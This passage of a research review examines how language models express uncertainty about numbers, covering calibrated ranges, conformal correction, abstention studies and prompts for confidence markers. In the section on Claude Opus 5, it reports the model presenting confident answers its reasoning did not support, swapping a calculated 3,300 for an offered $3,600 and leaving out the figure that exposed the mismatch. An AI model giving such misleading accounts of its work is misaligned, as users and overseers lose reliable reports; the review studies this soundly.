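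Models do better on forecasts but still fall short of the target coverage. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 questions about quantities that news reports would later settle, such as the 2025 silver supply deficit, and gave them a tool to search older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90% ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was over 100,000.

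The models also gave worse ranges when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt asked for 90% ranges and 68% when it specified no level. A range that a chatbot offers unprompted also has no stated level, so it is probably narrower than a 90% range.

For a marker, it matters even more whether ranges widen when estimates are worse. A model whose ranges were all half as wide as they should be could still show which of its numbers are least reliable. Qin and Andriushchenko plotted the width of each range against the distance from its midpoint to the true value, with both divided by the true value. Every model's ranges widened as its errors grew, but some widened much more than others.

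Part of that trend may come from dividing both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose the true value is 100. A range of 90 to 110 has a relative width of 0.2 and no error, while a range of 900 to 1,100 has a relative width of 2 and an error of 9. Both ranges extend 10% on either side of their midpoints, so the model expressed the same doubt in both cases, yet the second looks much wider on the plot. Dividing the width by the model's own estimate would remove this effect.

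When a model answered after one round of searching, its range contained the true value about 86% of the time, compared with 65% after five rounds. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to harder questions needing more searches. A reader who can see the search history could treat many searches as a mild warning, even if the answer has no marker.

### What overconfident ranges do to a marker

A designer could turn ranges into markers by calculating the spread from each range, applying the formula above, and adding "uncertain" whenever the chance of being right falls below the threshold. The best result in the study by Hobor and colleagues came from a model whose 95% ranges held the true value 44% of the time.

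If the errors are normal and centred on zero, a range that holds 44% of them extends only 0.58 true standard deviations each way. The model treats the same distance as 1.96 standard deviations, so its real spread is $1.96/0.58 \approx 3.4$ times what it implies. For a range that holds the true value 9% of the time, the factor is about 17. The chances that the designer calculates are then badly off:

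| Chance calculated from the range | Actual chance if 95% ranges hold 44% | Actual chance if they hold 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 3% |
| 75% | 27% | 5% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |
| 99% | 56% | 12% |

At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, a number that only just goes unmarked has a 27% chance of being right. Even a number with a calculated probability of 99% should carry a marker, because its actual chance of being right is 56%, which is still below the threshold. The marker will therefore appear too rarely, so correct-answer retention will look excellent but error capture will be poor.

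If every range is too narrow by the same factor, the designer can easily fix this by multiplying each range's width by 3.4 or, equivalently, lowering the cut-off by that factor. Either change marks many more numbers. If the factor differs from question to question, some very doubtful numbers have narrower ranges than fairly safe ones, and no cut-off can mark those doubtful numbers without also marking the safer ones.

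Whether a wide range should trigger the marker also depends on which failure the marker is supposed to catch. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) trained models, though not language models, to predict numbers from 18 tabular datasets. Wide ranges were a good sign of large errors in the predicted value, with an AUROC of 0.72. But for ranges that missed the true value, the AUROC was 0.38, below chance (0.5), so those ranges tended to be narrow, since a wider range is more likely to contain the true value. A marker triggered by wide ranges would have caught many bad estimates but left the most misleading ranges unmarked. Training a separate part of the model to predict which answers to withhold worked better than a cut-off on width on all 18 datasets.

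### Conformal correction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for widening ranges until they hold the true value as often as they should. It treats the model as a black box. Hobor and colleagues used a version that works as follows for 95% ranges:

1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers, and get a value and a 95% range from the model for each.
2. Divide each error by the width of the stated range. If the model answered 500 with a range of 480 to 520 and the true value is 560, the score is $60/40 = 1.5$.
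3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. For a new question, replace the model's range with its value plus or minus $q$ times the width it stated.

If $q$ is 2 and the model answers 2,600 with a range of 2,550 to 2,650, the corrected range is 2,400 to 2,800. It now contains CERN's figure of 2,660, but it is four times as wide.

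The method works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones by score, so its score is at most $q$ at least 95% of the time, however badly the model estimates its own uncertainty. After the correction, interval coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset that Hobor and colleagues tried. Epstein and colleagues used a variant that adds a fixed amount to both ends of every range. It brought the small models' coverage close to the requested levels, and at the 99% level it more than halved their average interval score.

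Hobor and colleagues report that $q$ was typically between 2 and 5 and conclude that the ranges had to become 2 to 5 times wider. But their formula puts $q$ full widths on each side of the value, so a range centred on the value becomes 4 to 10 times wider.

They also recommend at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19. With only 15, step 3 would select the sixteenth score, which doesn't exist. Hobor and colleagues mostly had up to 30 questions per group. With 30, the rule selects the largest score, so the model's worst answer sets the width of all its later ranges.

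The new question must also resemble the old ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the guarantee assumes all the questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that this assumption fails when the new ones come from a different domain. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was much more overconfident on population statistics than on forecasts. Its 90% ranges held the true value 65 to 73% of the time in a version of the forecasting test where it received background information and no search tool, while its 95% ranges held it about 43% of the time on population statistics. If errors are roughly normal, the ranges needed to be about 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide for the forecasts and about 3.5 times as wide for the population statistics. Someone who calibrated on forecasts and then asked about population statistics would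 get "95%" ranges that held the true value only about 60 to 67% of the time.

Even where the guarantee holds, it holds only on average over all questions. Misses can still cluster among the narrow ranges, as they did for Rubi and Katz, and a marker based on width would not flag them.

Conformal correction also does not move a range that is centred in the wrong place. On American health statistics, the models in the study by Hobor and colleagues gave a median estimate of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. A conformal range can reach the true value only by extending equally far in the other direction, where the true value almost never is. Poor centring may affect a minority of misses. In *CausalDS* (2026), where models estimated causal effects from data, 72% of the ranges that missed the true value were centred close enough to it but were too narrow. In another 27%, the estimate was more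 than 25% off.

The most important limit for markers is that conformal correction doesn't change the order of the ranges by width, because it multiplies every width by the same $q$ or adds the same amount to each. A designer who marks the widest 30% of ranges will mark the same numbers before and after the correction. The designer can use the correction to decide how many numbers to mark, but it can't raise the best J available from the ranges of a single group of questions.

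### Abstention on number questions

The evidence so far concerns numbers that models gave, and there is much less on whether they withhold the ones they should. In SimpleQA Verified, 19% of questions have a number as the answer, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the test. But both Haas and colleagues and Epoch AI report abstention only for all questions together. In the results from Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 failed to commit to an answer on 64.5% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1.1%. (The column is headed "Hedged", but it excludes hedged responses that settle on one answer.) These totals wouldn't show whether either model behaves differently on numbers than on names.

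The replies needed to fill this gap may already exist. Epoch AI used to ask its questions without telling models to guess, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time. In August 2026 it began adding an instruction to guess, which cut abstention from 15% to under 1% on average across the models it retested. The earlier replies show when a model abstained, and the later ones contain the guesses it made when told to. Sorting both sets by answer type would give capture, retention and J for about 190 number questions per model.

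*PhantomBench* (2026) asks only about things that don't exist and splits its results by type of question. Models invented answers less often when asked for a date or a place than when asked what the thing meant, where it came from or how people used it. One possible explanation in the paper is that date and place questions allow fewer plausible answers. Quantities might resemble dates in this respect, but the paper has no separate results for them.

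The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Hobor and colleagues, whose questions all asked for numbers. They counted replies that lacked a usable value and range, most of which were refusals to estimate or requests for clarification. These are the figures at high reasoning effort:

| Model | No usable answer | Median error when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 23% |
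| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 91% |

The less accurate models declined more often, which is encouraging, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which have no reasoning mode, never declined despite median errors of 39% and 45%. A comparison between models also can't show whether each one declined the questions it would have got wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 25% of the questions, but it could have picked them at random and still appear at the bottom of this table.

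At low effort, Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions and had a median error of 16%. At high effort, it answered every question and its median error rose to 21%. Hobor and colleagues think that it had skipped harder questions at low effort, which would suggest that this one model's abstentions were well placed. But the extra effort may also have changed its other answers, and a missing answer isn't always an abstention. For example, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions at low effort because it used up its token budget on reasoning before it could answer.

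## Internal confidence and the written marker

Sadi and colleagues found no hedge on about three quarters of the wrong answers they collected. A model may omit the marker because its internal confidence is high, as when it answers 2,531 for CERN's headcount on every attempt. It may also omit the marker despite low internal confidence, as when it gives a different headcount each time without hedging. Researchers have looked for hidden doubt in token probabilities, in activations and in the reasoning that models write before they answer, but only some of this work involves numbers.

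### Does low confidence lead to abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured a model's confidence before anyone mentioned abstaining, then tested whether it predicted later abstentions. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions, on facts of all kinds, into multiple-choice questions with four options. The experiment had four phases:

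1. The model picks one of the four options. The researchers take its internal confidence from the probability of the option it picks, after rescaling on separate questions so that confidence matches accuracy. In another prompt, they ask the model to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model answers the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
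3. The researchers alter the model's activations while it chooses among the five options.
4. The prompt states a threshold, from 0 to 100%, and tells the model to abstain if its confidence is lower.

For GPT-4o, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices in the second phase:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C \cdot \text{confidence} + \beta_D \cdot \text{difficulty}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

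With confidence as the only predictor, $\beta_C$ was −4.87. GPT-4o had a 50% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 77%. A logistic curve is steepest at the 50% point, where its slope is a quarter of the coefficient, or about −1.2. Near that point, a 10-percentage-point increase in confidence therefore cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The effect is smaller away from that point, and the curve implies that GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at a confidence of 97%.

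Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, the availability of related text on Wikipedia, or the question's wording did. The result for wording is some evidence that abstention doesn't follow a crude rule, such as abstaining whenever a question mentions something rare. But the numerical summary of the wording captured only 23% of the variation in wording, so the analysis could have missed a subtler rule.

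GPT-4o's abstentions therefore followed its internal confidence to some extent, but they followed its errors poorly. In the first phase, which works as a set of forced guesses, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. In the second phase it gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones and abstained on 566 questions. If its underlying choices stayed the same, it withheld 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones. That is an error capture rate of 0.63 and a correct-answer retention of 0.47, for a J of only 0.10. (The choices didn't stay exactly the same. GPT-4o's first choice remained its preferred option in 82% of cases.)

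The model's internal confidence was a much better guide, with an AUROC of 0.90 for separating right answers from wrong ones. If confidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, abstaining on the 566 least confident answers would have given a J of about 0.57. One reason for the gap may be that the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Another possible reason is that abstention was also predicted by the model's confidence ratings from the separate prompt, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did.

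In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it did not follow the specified threshold accurately. When its internal confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Given the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's confidence could affect its abstentions, but only with certain wordings.

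### What the intervention changed

The third phase used Gemma because altering activations requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't offer for GPT-4o. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the average activations for the low-confidence questions from the average for the high-confidence ones, then added a small positive or negative multiple of the difference to Gemma's activations while it processed 500 other questions.

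With its activations unchanged, Gemma abstained 28% of the time. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The experiment changed the activations directly and kept the questions fixed. This rules out a third factor that could otherwise explain a correlation between confidence and abstention, such as an odd question that lowers confidence and separately prompts abstention.

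The intervention may have changed more than confidence. The researchers ranked questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option (option 5), so the resulting direction may reflect a general tendency to pick option 5 as well as doubt about the answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstention to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which is close to the behaviour they want to explain.

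The intervention also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, 59% of the answers Gemma still gave were right. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it gave about 60 more answers per 100 questions, and about 51% of those extra answers were right. Gemma's internal confidence only weakly predicted whether an answer was right (AUROC 0.62), and a simple classifier that read its activations just before the answer did no better (0.59). Most of Gemma's errors on these questions apparently came with no internal sign that these methods could detect.

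All these models had to answer with almost no visible reasoning, and choosing among four options is easier than producing a headcount. The researchers also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Excluding it makes sense for fitting a curve, but when a model rarely abstains, it is especially useful to know whether doubt is missing or just unexpressed.

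### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it starts to answer. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows, and others came with a text that lacked the answer.

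Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and defined

$$\Delta = \text{highest score of any other token} - \text{highest score of an abstention token}.$$

If $\Delta$ is at least 0, the model tends to answer. This simple test agreed with the full reply 97.6% of the time.

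To find the responsible parts, the researchers put adjustable gates on the most promising attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the two main kinds of component in these models. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close every gate. The circuit consists of the components whose gates resisted this pressure, which were 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

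Nguyen and colleagues call the components that stayed open "commitment-promoting" and those that stayed closed "abstention-promoting". In their account, the push towards answering builds up in earlier layers, and the push towards abstention comes later and is often too weak to reverse it. The labels are a little misleading, because removing the "commitment-promoting" components flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Those components also seem to help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

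The researchers then multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by three. This reduced fabrication, in the sense of starting to answer an unanswerable question, in all ten models, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Unanswerable questions answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38% | 15% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 13% | 7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20% | 11% |
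| Ministral 3 14B | 38% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 23% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 25% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 41% |

The average fabrication rate on unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which the models abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. J, calculated with unanswerable questions in place of errors, was 0.38 before the change and 0.39 after. The amplification made the models more cautious overall but hardly improved their choice of when to abstain. Multiplying by 100 or 1,000 didn't help either, and for most of the models fabrication returned almost to its original rate.

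A second experiment is better evidence that the models contain information they don't use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the circuit's components and decide when to abstain. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a rule based on the sign of $\Delta$, and reduced needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also beat the rule on two sets of questions it hadn't seen in training. A similar classifier that read random components outside the circuit was about as accurate as the rule.

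Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions. A model might contain a clear signal that a memo leaves out CERN's headcount but no signal that its remembered headcount is four years out of date.

### Reading the spread of a number before the model writes it

An answer such as "2,660" usually takes several tokens, so the probability of the first digit is a poor measure of how widely the model's possible answers vary. Sampling many answers would show that spread, but Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to estimate it from the model's activations before the model writes anything.

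Researchers gave Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 next values for each series. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, on the model's activations at the end of each series. The probe predicts seven quantiles of the samples, including the 5th and 95th percentiles, by predicting each one's order of magnitude and then its value on that scale. The range between the predicted 5th and 95th percentiles should contain 90% of the model's samples. On artificial series, it contained about 91%.

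This matches the model's own behaviour, not the truth. If Llama continued a series with 2,531 in nearly every sample, an accurate probe would report a very narrow range, even if the real next value was 2,660. If $s$ is the probe's spread, the earlier formula would give the chance that another sample from the model lands close to its answer, not the chance that the answer is right. Piskorz and colleagues compared single predictions with the true next values and found that the probe's errors were about as large as the model's. They didn't test whether the ranges contained the true values.

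The probe was also less accurate on unfamiliar data. On real series such as air passenger numbers, its 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the model's samples when it had trained on parts of the same collections, 82.1% for collections it hadn't seen, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series. Continuing a series is also a different task from recalling a headcount. Still, the experiment shows that a model's activations can contain a measure of numerical uncertainty before the model writes the first digit, early enough to affect whether a marker appears.

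### Confident answers from Claude Opus 5

Doubt sometimes appears in newer models' written reasoning but not in their answers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a review of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. Claude Opus 4.8 summarised them, Claude models read about 400 in full, and a human examined the notable claims. The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident answers that its reasoning didn't support.

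In one example, Opus 5 had to solve a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it called B the typical answer for such puzzles and settled on B "without clearer net". Its reply presented B as the result of analyzing the pattern, but no such analysis appears in the reasoning. Most cases of this kind involved mathematics. Anthropic calls the number of cases surprising but doesn't give a rate.

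More rarely, the final answer differed from the one in the reasoning, and most of these cases involved numbers that the model had to estimate or read from a figure. Asked to score how likely some code was to compile, Opus 5 settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning and then answered 0.82 without explanation. The change is small, and it's hard to say whether it reflects doubt. In a clearer case, from Anthropic's internal use, Opus 5 calculated a company's working capital as 3,300, which was not among the options offered. It answered $3,600, presented this as the result of a subtraction, and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch. Misleading explanations at least this serious occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the replies that Anthropic monitored.

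Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns the activations at each token into a short verbal description. When the model invented facts, these descriptions repeatedly labeled the content as fabricated. If the descriptions are accurate, the model's internal state distinguished some invented facts from real ones, but its answers presented both the same way.

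We can't tell from these readings how often that happens. They came mostly from an early snapshot of Opus 5, not the released version, and from transcripts that other monitoring systems had already flagged as concerning. Anthropic also told the Claude-based investigator to look for mismatches between internal representations and visible behaviour. Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool produces similar descriptions when the model states something true, so we can't judge how reliable the readings are as a warning signal. They might catch many fabrications but also raise many false alarms.

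### Missing doubt or unexpressed doubt

The two explanations make different predictions, and a researcher could test them on the same set of wrong numbers:

| | High internal confidence in the wrong number | Low internal confidence that the answer doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the question again | Mostly the same number | Different numbers |
| Prompting for markers | More markers, but J stays about the same | Capture rises more than retention falls |
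| Training the model to express its internal confidence | These errors stay unmarked | J rises, including on new subjects |
| Supplying a source or better training data | Can correct the error | Can correct the error, but better expression alone would help |

A rise in markers doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Gemma abstained far more under the right paraphrase, but Kumaran and colleagues' other results suggest that its confidence contained little information about which answers were wrong. GPT-4o's confidence, by contrast, contained much more of this information than its abstentions revealed. Better prompts or training should therefore help GPT-4o more than Gemma on these questions.

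Each explanation can account for different errors by the same model. In the running example, a model gets 40 of 100 figures wrong and leaves 16 of them unmarked. Suppose its internal confidence is high for 10 of those 16 and low for the other 6. If its markers perfectly reflected its internal confidence, capture could rise from 24/40 to 30/40 and, with no added false alarms, J could rise from 0.50 to 0.65. The remaining 10 errors would stay unmarked until the model got new information or learned from graded answers that it tends to be wrong about such figures.

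Training may also explain why doubt present in a model's activations is missing from its answer. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) cites earlier research that found a bias against hedged text in the human preference data used in training. A model could learn from such data to leave out words of doubt without becoming more certain of its answers. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3 to state well-calibrated confidence, which stayed moderately calibrated when the questions changed. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that improved the calibration of hedges. Both results fit better with doubt that is present but unexpressed than with doubt that is absent, but calibration alone doesn't show how many individual errors a model can learn to mark.

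## Asking for markers in the prompt

If a model has doubts that its answers don't show, the cheapest thing to try is asking for them. Researchers have tried four main kinds of instruction, nearly always on short factual questions of all kinds, not on numbers alone:

- **Permission:** "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'"
- **Stated confidence:** "Give your confidence about your answer as a decimal between 0 and 1."
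- **Payoffs:** "+0.4 points if you answer 'I don't know,' and -1 point" for a wrong answer.
- **A threshold:** "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%."

If a prompt only permits the model to mark a number "cannot verify", the model determines how much doubt justifies a marker. If the prompt asks for a confidence level with each number, the reader can decide that instead. A prompt can also set payoffs for correct, wrong and marked answers, which imply a cut-off that the model has to work out. A prompt with a confidence threshold states the cut-off directly.

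### Permission, confidence and payoffs on the same questions

Zong and colleagues compared the first three on PopQA's 14,267 questions. Their method, I-CALM, combines all three with five general principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." To test stated confidence on its own, they ranked each model's answers by the confidence it gave and withheld the lowest-ranked answers until the share of questions answered matched I-CALM's.

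| Model and instruction | Coverage | Wrong among given answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 97% | 53% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini, permission | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini, cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain question | 100% | 44% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, permission | 70% | 33% | 0.31 |
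| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cut-off on stated confidence | 71% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 96% | 68% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, permission | 0.2% | 12% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, cut-off on stated confidence | 45% | 57% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.49 |

Given the same sentence of permission not to answer, Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama almost none. GPT-5 mini's answers became much more reliable, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

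I-CALM had the best J on Gemini and Llama, while a simple cut-off on stated confidence did better on GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by 28.7% on average over the best alternative at the same coverage. That figure is the mean of three percentage changes (−8%, +16% and +78%), so most of the gain comes from Llama, the weakest model. The average J was 0.44 for I-CALM and 0.36 for the cut-off, a gain of 21%.

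The models may abstain less often than this in ordinary use, because the prompts the researchers list for this comparison ask for "I don't know" and a best guess in one reply, as in their preliminary experiment.

They repeated the comparison on SimpleQA Verified, where about a fifth of the answers are numbers, but didn't report results for those separately. The ranking of the prompts changed on this dataset. GPT-5 mini had a J of 0.23 with the cut-off, 0.11 with I-CALM and 0.10 with permission. Gemini did best with plain permission, with a J of 0.18 compared with 0.09 for I-CALM. Only Llama clearly benefited from I-CALM, with a J of 0.27 compared with 0.06 for the cut-off. The retention rates are noisy because the models knew few of these answers (GPT-5 mini got about 13% right with a plain question), but the results don't suggest that one prompt is best for all models.

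Removing parts of I-CALM shows what each contributes on GPT-5 mini and PopQA:

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong among given answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Asking for a confidence score more than doubled coverage and raised J. Without it, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to about what it was with bare permission. By contrast, the payoffs and principles made the model withhold more answers, and most of the extra withheld answers were wrong.

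The principle about assumptions and evidence is the closest to "mark anything you cannot verify". On its own, it reduced the error rate among the answers the model gave from 42% to 37%, nearly as much as all five principles together. But when Zong and colleagues also counted the best guesses that followed each "I don't know", it raised the error rate from 56% to 61%. The wording seems to have changed the answers themselves as well as which ones the model withheld.

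### The size of the payoff

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)\beta > \gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{1+\beta}.$$

With a penalty of 1, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. A model that did this arithmetic should answer far fewer questions. GPT-5 mini hardly changed:

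| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Coverage without the principles | Coverage with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 0.5 | 85% | |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 69% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% | 61% |

Mentioning a reward lowered coverage by 16 points. Quadrupling the reward lowered coverage by another 4 points without the principles and didn't lower it with them. GPT-4o mini's coverage changed just as little with the size of the reward.

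With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is above 0.99, yet GPT-5 mini's capture and retention were within a point of their values at a penalty of 1. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the best strategy was never to answer, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers. The payoffs evidently worked as a general hint to be careful.

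Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same insensitivity in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Their prompts stated penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 points, which imply confidence thresholds for answering from 9% to 99%. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were usually wrong, abstention barely rose as the penalty increased. The models' stated confidence also stayed about the same, so higher confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. Telling them to "use this confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain" made almost no difference.

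### Offering "I abstain"

A model has to calculate the threshold from the payoffs, so it might do better if the prompt states the threshold. Moon tested this on the 12 versions of small open models, using the bracketed rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In half of the runs, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At $t = 0.75$ this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it, so the higher abstention doesn't show that the models understood the rule. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose.

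Abstention was already 93% at $t = 0.5$, so it had little room to increase. But Moon points out that four other open models abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Other changes of wording had much larger effects than the threshold did. These are the averages for the 12 versions on 500 questions:

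| Text added to the question | Abstention |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The rule at 75%, plus a request for a reply of a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure" | 10% |
| The rule at 75% | 20% |
| The same threshold as a 3-point penalty for errors | 24% |
| The same threshold as 0.75 points for "I don't know" | 35% |
| The "I abstain" line with no rule | 54% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
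| The rule at 75%, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Five of these prompts express the same threshold in different words or with a harmless request for brevity, yet abstention ranges from 9% to 35%. Permission alone produced more abstention than any of the five. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, and Moon couldn't fully separate the two effects. The difference probably comes from naming the reply, because abstention fell when the request for brevity restricted the format without naming one.

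### Testing whether a model follows the threshold

Moon used a consistency check that doesn't require knowing what a model believes. If a model follows the threshold rule and its beliefs stay the same, raising the threshold can make it withhold an answer it gave before, but can't make it answer a question it previously withheld. For example, a model that abstains on CERN's headcount at a threshold of 50% must give its answer at most a 50% chance of being right, so it can't answer the same question at a threshold of 90%.

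Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the 12 versions broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released OLMo 3 7B broke it on 40%. Some reversals may be noise, and the stated threshold could conceivably change a model's beliefs, so not every reversal is necessarily a mistake.

Passing the check proves little, however, because a model that always abstains passes perfectly. With the "I abstain" line, OLMo 3 abstained on about 97% of questions at every threshold and was almost perfectly consistent. If it had been following the rule, it would have rated nearly every answer as more likely wrong than right. But when Moon asked for its confidence in a separate turn, it reported at least 90% for 93% of its answers.

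A model could fail because it can't estimate its chance of being right or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. To isolate the comparison, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt showed the model its own answer to one of 50 questions, stated that the answer had a probability $c$ of being correct, added the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If $P(c,t)$ is the probability that the model chooses to give it, Moon's measure of response to the threshold is

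$$E = \underset{c\,=\,60,\,70,\,80,\,85\%}{\text{mean}}\big[P(c,0.5)-P(c,0.9)\big] \;-\; \underset{c\,=\,20,\,40,\,95\%}{\text{mean}}\big[P(c,0.5)-P(c,0.9)\big].$$

An answer with a 70% chance of being right should pass at $t = 0.5$ and fail at $t = 0.9$, so the first term should be 1. An answer with a 20% chance should fail at both thresholds and one with a 95% chance should pass at both, so the second term should be 0. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of any general caution that a higher number in the prompt might cause. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

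The 12 versions averaged 0.037. OLMo 3 did respond a little to the stated threshold. At $t = 0.5$, it was as likely to give the answer as to abstain when $c$ was 55%. At $t = 0.9$, this happened when $c$ was 68%. Its effective threshold therefore rose by 13 points when the stated threshold rose by 40.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied on their own assessment of the answer about as much as on the supplied probability, so their low scores may partly reflect disagreement with that probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the abstract choice, the average rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Some models can apparently compare two percentages but don't do so when the prompt includes a real answer. Qwen3-14B, tested separately, scored 0.46 even with its own answer present, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on ordinary questions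 by only 3.4 points.

### Models that did respond

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still lost between 1.0 and 1.5 points per question at a penalty of 9, according to the figures that Moon reproduces. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o also abstained more at higher thresholds, but it abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model following the 10% threshold would never have abstained.

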